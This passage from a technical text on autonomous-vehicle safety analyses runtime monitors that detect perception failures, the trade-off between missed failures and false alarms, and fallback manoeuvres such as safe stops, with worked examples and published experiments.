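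The guarantee requires independent runs and a simulator that reproduces reality exactly. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that no simulator does, and derive limits that tolerate a stated difference between simulation and reality. The simplest correction of this kind adds the total variation distance d between simulated and real drives to the limit, just as d reduced the coverage of a conformal margin on a new road. If the limit from simulation is 0.1% and d is 0.5%, the real failure probability is at most 0.6%.

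Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's figures. A ten-minute drive at 20 miles per hour covers 3.3 miles, so the matching limit is about 13 injury crashes in a million drives. Supporting that limit with 95% confidence takes about 240,000 simulated drives without an injury crash, or 800,000 miles, which a developer could repeat after every software update. But d would also have to be well below 13 in a million, and checking this would take a similar number of real drives, from which the developer could calculate the limit directly. The simulator therefore reduces the real mileage needed only if a value of d measured for one version of the software still holds for the next.

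## Monitors that detect perception failures and switch to a fallback manoeuvre

The guarantees so far assume that the perception system makes errors and cover manoeuvres that tolerate them. A vehicle can also run a monitor, a program that checks the perception system during driving and raises an alarm when the percepts look unreliable, for example because camera and radar disagree. The vehicle then abandons its plan and performs a fallback manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop.

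### Missed failures and unnecessary stops

Suppose perception fails dangerously in a share f of encounters. The monitor misses a share m of these failures, and it raises a false alarm in a share a of the encounters without a failure. An undetected failure ends in a collision with probability h, and a fallback manoeuvre with probability r. The risk per encounter is then

f·m·h + f·(1 − m)·r + (1 − f)·a·r.

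The first term covers undetected failures, and the other two cover the fallback after true and false alarms. An alarm that comes too late to prevent a collision counts as a miss.

For example, let f be 1 in 10,000 and h be 10%. Without a monitor, the risk is 10 collisions per million encounters. With a monitor that misses 5% of failures and a fallback that ends in a collision once in 10,000 times, the risk depends mainly on how often the monitor raises false alarms.

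| False-alarm rate | Collisions from undetected failures, per million encounters | Collisions from the fallback, per million encounters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 1.01 | 1.51 |
| 4% | 0.5 | 4.01 | 4.51 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 10.01 | 10.51 |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the vehicle makes more than 100 unnecessary stops for each justified one, and the unnecessary stops cause two thirds of the collisions. At 10%, the vehicle would be slightly safer without the monitor. A more sensitive monitor can therefore increase the risk. If engineers cut the miss rate from 5% to 1% but the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 4%, the total collision risk rises from 1.51 to 4.11.

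### Alarms only for failures that affect the plan

One way to avoid unnecessary stops is to ignore failures that don't matter. A missed car that is parked behind the vehicle requires no reaction, while a missed car in the lane it is about to enter does. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, developed a monitor that makes this distinction in five steps:

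1. A diagnostic program compares intermediate results and infers which part of the perception system has failed. For example, the radar may have found an obstacle that the camera missed, and the sensor fusion may have discarded the radar's report.
2. Another program generates plausible scenes, in which it corrects the failure. Here it adds an obstacle where the radar measured one.
3. A neural network predicts 1,000 ways in which the traffic could develop from the perceived scene and 1,000 from the plausible scenes. Each prediction receives a cost, which is higher the more dangerous it is, for example because less time remains before a collision.
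4. The monitor picks a cost limit c that a chosen share p of the predictions for the perceived scene stay within, such as 90%.
5. It calculates a lower bound on the relative scenario risk, which is the probability that the cost exceeds c in the plausible scene when it does not in the perceived one. If the lower bound is above 0.9, the monitor raises an alarm.

The bound in step 5 has to allow for any dependence between the two costs, since the scenes are largely the same. Let v be the probability that the cost in the plausible scene stays within c. Both costs can't stay within c more often than this one does, so the probability that both do is at most v. The cost in the perceived scene stays within c with probability p. When it does, the other cost therefore also does with a probability of at most v/p, and the relative risk is at least

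1 − v/p.

With p = 0.9 and v = 0.05, the bound is 0.94. Because v and c come from samples, the monitor adds 3.9 percentage points to v and picks c at the 93.9% level instead of 90%. If v is still 0.05 with this c, the corrected bound is just above 0.90 and the alarm goes off. If v is 0.5, the corrected bound is only 0.4 and the vehicle carries on, even though the corrected scene is more dangerous than the limit in half of the predictions.

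Antonante and colleagues built 100 scenarios of 20 seconds in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded driving, and added perception failures such as phantom obstacles, missed road users and wrong speeds. The vehicle collided in 24 of them. One comparison monitor raises an alarm when the plausible scene's collision probability exceeds both that of the perceived scene and a threshold. The other assumes that all road users steer towards a collision. The counts in the table are calculated from the published rates.

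| Monitor | Collisions with an alarm (of 24) | Harmless scenarios with an alarm (of 76) | Average warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative risk, p = 0.99 | 22 | 5 | 4.7 s |
| Relative risk, p = 0.90 | 23 | 19 | 5.3 s |
| Collision probability, threshold 0.99 | 22 | 57 | 4.3 s |
| Worst-case reactions | 23 | 71 | 7.1 s |

All four monitors caught nearly every collision, so they differ mainly in their false alarms. The worst-case monitor raised an alarm in 71 of the 76 harmless scenarios. But every scenario contained a perception failure, so the experiment doesn't show how often the monitors would interrupt normal driving. The best monitor missed 2 of 24 collisions, so its miss rate is at most 24% with 95% confidence.

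The printed formula can't produce the best row of the table. With p = 0.99 and 1,000 predictions, the sampling correction puts the cost limit at the 102.9% level, which does not exist, so the lower bound is zero and the monitor never raises an alarm. The software must have handled this case differently, perhaps by using the largest sampled cost, and the stated 90% confidence doesn't cover that. A finite limit would require about 15,000 predictions per scene. Even with 1,000, the calculation took 0.29 seconds on average on a powerful desktop computer.

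The plausible scenes in the test were also almost correct, because Antonante and colleagues generated them by adding a little random noise to the true scene. On the road, the scenes would have to come from the vehicle's own sensors, and the monitor would work only if at least one part of the perception system were right. If camera and LiDAR both miss a motorcycle, their outputs agree and the monitor has no basis for a correction. Cao and colleagues found that such joint misses are common at long range.

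### A fallback that is always within reach

An alarm only helps if the vehicle can still do something safe at that moment. A vehicle beside the container, with an oncoming car ahead, can't simply stop. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, therefore restrict normal driving so that a fallback always remains available. They use model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans a short stretch ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Engineers have to specify three things in advance:

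- an error bound within which the perception system's estimates count as reliable,
- measurements that stay correct when perception fails, such as the vehicle's speed from its wheel sensors,
- a recovery set, meaning states in which the vehicle can stay safe with these measurements alone, such as standing still at the roadside.

At every step, the controller computes a normal plan and a fallback plan that begin with the same command. The fallback plan may use only the measurements that remain available after a perception failure. Its reachable set, which allows for disturbances and every error within the bound, must stay in the safe region and end in the recovery set.

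Both plans begin with the same command, so the vehicle can still follow the rest of the fallback plan after an alarm, just as the framework of Pek and colleagues uses the stop from the old plan. If there is no alarm, the rest of the old fallback plan, followed by staying in the recovery set, is still a valid fallback, so the next planning step has at least one solution. The vehicle therefore stays safe as long as the monitor raises an alarm no later than the first error outside the bound.

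After pulling out to pass the container, the vehicle's fallback could be to finish passing without seeing the oncoming lane again. To allow for the oncoming car's worst-case behaviour, that car would then have to be at least the 116 metres away calculated earlier, instead of 100. In one of the simulations, a drone that had to cross a busy road slowed down before the road until it had found a path to a landing place on the other side. A comparison planner looked for a landing place only after its vision had failed, and crashed on the road.

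The monitor's miss rate also needs a limit. Sinha and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, on images taken in good conditions. It reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so the reconstruction error serves as an anomaly score. To calibrate the alarm threshold, they recorded complete runs, compared the perception estimates with the true values, and noted the score at the first failure in each run.

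Suppose engineers have 99 such scores and set the threshold at the fifth lowest. By the same rank argument as for conformal margins, the miss rate is at most 5% if the next failure is exchangeable with the recorded ones. The paper's version breaks ties at random and has a slightly looser bound. Because only the first failure of a run counts, the bound covers the whole run, no matter how often the monitor checks or how similar successive images are. The tradeoff is that the vehicle can't resume normal driving after an alarm.

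The tests used the flight simulator X-Plane 11, in which a network kept an aircraft on the centre line of a runway. Sinha and colleagues trained the network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then let rain, snow or darkness set in during the run. The fallback was to brake to a stop. After 100 calibration runs, the miss rate in 900 test runs stayed below its bound at every setting, with almost no false alarms even at a bound of 5%. With a bound of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the aircraft that stopped would have left the runway without the alarm, so fewer than a fifth of the stops were unnecessary. The test runs came from the same mix of weather as the calibration runs, and nothing else was moving on the runway, so stopping carried no risk.

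### Why a limit on misses requires recorded failures

Recordings of correct perception show how high the anomaly score gets in normal operation, but they don't show how low it can be during a failure. If every recorded score lies between 1 and 3, a failure might score 10 or 2. The method of Sinha and colleagues needs at least 20 recorded failures to bound the miss rate at 5%, and at least 100 to bound it at 1%. With fewer, the monitor always raises an alarm, just as a conformal margin becomes infinite when there are too few recordings.

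If perception fails dangerously in one encounter out of 10,000, engineers need about 200,000 encounters to record 20 failures, or 100,000 hours at two encounters an hour. This testing is worthwhile because a monitor that misses 5% of failures divides the risk from undetected failures by 20. Engineers would need 20 times as many encounters to show the same reduction through a lower failure rate for the detector alone.

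Engineers could collect failures faster by driving in heavy rain at night or by covering part of the lens, but the recorded failures would then differ from those on ordinary roads. The monitor's miss rate could exceed the bound by up to the total variation distance between the two distributions. Suppose 10% of future failures are of a new kind, such as a smear on the lens that the autoencoder reconstructs without difficulty. The monitor could miss all of these and 5% of the rest, so its miss rate could reach 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%. Engineers can't learn whether the anomaly score reacts to a new kind of failure until they have an example of it.

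### Worst-case driving around an unusual pedestrian

Engineers who have no recorded failures can still limit false alarms. *Out-of-Distribution Runtime Adaptation with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) does this for forecasts of where a pedestrian will walk. Ten small neural networks predict the pedestrian's next position from its last 14 positions. Their predictions differ more when the movement is less like their training data, so the spread of the predictions measures how unfamiliar the movement is.

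The threshold comes from 100 recorded crossings by ordinary pedestrians, with one spread value taken from each so that the values are independent. It is the 97th smallest value, which an ordinary movement exceeds with a probability of about 4%. The controller plans around the predicted path while the spread is below the threshold, and otherwise keeps clear of every position the pedestrian could reach at up to 4.5 metres per second. It checks the spread again about every 0.2 seconds and can return to normal planning once the spread falls below the threshold.

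In the simulation, a car approached a pedestrian crossing at 10 metres per second. In ten runs, the pedestrian followed a recorded path. In ten others, the pedestrian began normally but after 1.3 seconds ran straight at the car to force a collision.

| Controller | Ordinary pedestrian | Pedestrian who runs at the car |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted path only | No collision, car passed in 70% of runs | Collisions |
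| Worst case only | No collision, car never reached its goal | No collision |
| Switch between the two | No collision, car passed in 60% of runs | No collision |

The switch kept the safety of the second controller and most of the availability of the first. But ten runs without a collision show only, with 95% confidence, that the collision rate with such a pedestrian is below 26%.

The monitor raised 12 false alarms in 270 checks of ordinary behaviour, or 4.4%, close to the calibrated 4%. At nearly five checks a second, that is roughly one every five seconds while a pedestrian is near. Each one only makes the car drive more cautiously for a moment, but the same rate would make the monitor unusable if it triggered an emergency stop instead.

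The monitor also failed to detect the pedestrian's change in behaviour in 20 of the 230 checks that followed it, or 8.7%. This miss rate has no guaranteed bound, and it is better understood as a delay, because the misses were the first two checks after the change in each of the ten runs. The networks use 14 past positions, which cover about 0.6 seconds, and at those two checks most of the positions still showed an ordinary walk. The third check comes about 0.4 seconds after the first, and in that time the car travels 4 metres and the pedestrian nearly 2.

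Unlike Fallback-Safe MPC, the controller doesn't ensure in advance that worst-case driving will still have a safe solution when the alarm comes. If a pedestrian 5 metres away turns towards the car, the switch may be too late. The ten networks could also agree on a wrong forecast, and then the spread would stay small and there would be no alarm. Contreras and colleagues assume that the car knows the pedestrian's position exactly, so the monitor can't help with a pedestrian the detector has missed.

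### When stopping is the hazard

A fallback manoeuvre should bring the vehicle to what engineers call a minimal risk condition, such as being stopped on the hard shoulder. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research on such manoeuvres in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*. They found that most methods assume idealised fault detection and that researchers rarely analyse how the fallback depends on perception. They also warn that a fallback can itself cause a collision when other drivers don't behave as the model assumes.

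When a vehicle brakes on a motorway as a fallback, braking gently reduces the risk to people behind it but increases the risk to those ahead. Suppose the vehicle drives at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and the driver behind reacts after 1 second and brakes at 6 m/s². If the vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², it stops within 56 metres, while the car behind needs 105. Avoiding a collision then requires a gap of at least 49 metres, and many drivers leave less. If the vehicle brakes at only 3 m/s², a gap of 3 metres is enough, but the vehicle travels 150 metres in 10 seconds while its perception is unreliable.

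After the stop, the vehicle blocks a lane. If 100 cars approach in the ten minutes before help arrives, and one driver in 100,000 fails to react, the risk of a collision is 1 in 1,000, ten times the value of r in the example at the start of this section. A false-alarm rate of 1% would then cause 10 collisions per million encounters, as many as the vehicle would have without a monitor. Speeds are lower in a junction, but a stationary vehicle there can block crossing traffic and ambulances.

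A better stopping place is usually further away, and the vehicle has to perceive whether that place is free. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, then pulled over towards the kerb as its fallback and dragged her about 6 metres. According to Cruise's recall report to NHTSA, the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. A monitor would not have helped if it had relied on the same classification.

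A fallback manoeuvre needs information that the perception failure has not corrupted. Fallback-Safe MPC uses the last reliable estimate and the measurements that remain reliable. The estimate quickly becomes outdated, because a pedestrian who can run at 4.5 metres per second may be anywhere within 13.5 metres of their last estimated position after 3 seconds. It also omits any motorcycle that the detector missed before the alarm.

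Zheng and colleagues describe a "blind safe stop" that uses only wheel-speed and steering sensors, so it works even after a complete loss of external positioning. But if the vehicle's heading is off by 1 degree, it drifts 2.6 metres sideways over 150 metres and leaves its lane. Other planners fill the area that the failed sensor covered with phantom obstacles. This is safer than treating the area as empty, but it may leave the vehicle no path to the hard shoulder.

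A vehicle can also stop and ask a remote operator for help, which might get it past the container when its own planner can't. Many vehicles may need help at once, though. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars could treat dark traffic lights as stop signs, but some asked remote staff for confirmation first. Waymo later said that a surge of these requests had delayed the answers and added to the congestion.

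A monitor that can only switch between normal driving and a full stop has difficulty with gradual failures, such as a camera slowly losing its calibration. Zheng and colleagues point out that such a monitor may react late or switch back and forth. They describe a 2026 controller that instead widens its safety margin continuously as its uncertainty grows. This avoids abrupt manoeuvres, but the margin is too small whenever the controller underestimates its uncertainty.

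A vehicle can also slow down before perception fails if it monitors the conditions that cause failures. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used simulated drives of their parking system to learn limits on light, fog, rain, sun angle and speed within which the system is safe. The published rules still need checking because two of them conflict. For the same light, fog and sun angle, one forbids any speed above about 44 km/h, while the other permits speeds above about 57 km/h when there is little rain. At 60 km/h in light rain, a monitor using both rules would get contradictory results on whether to raise an alarm.
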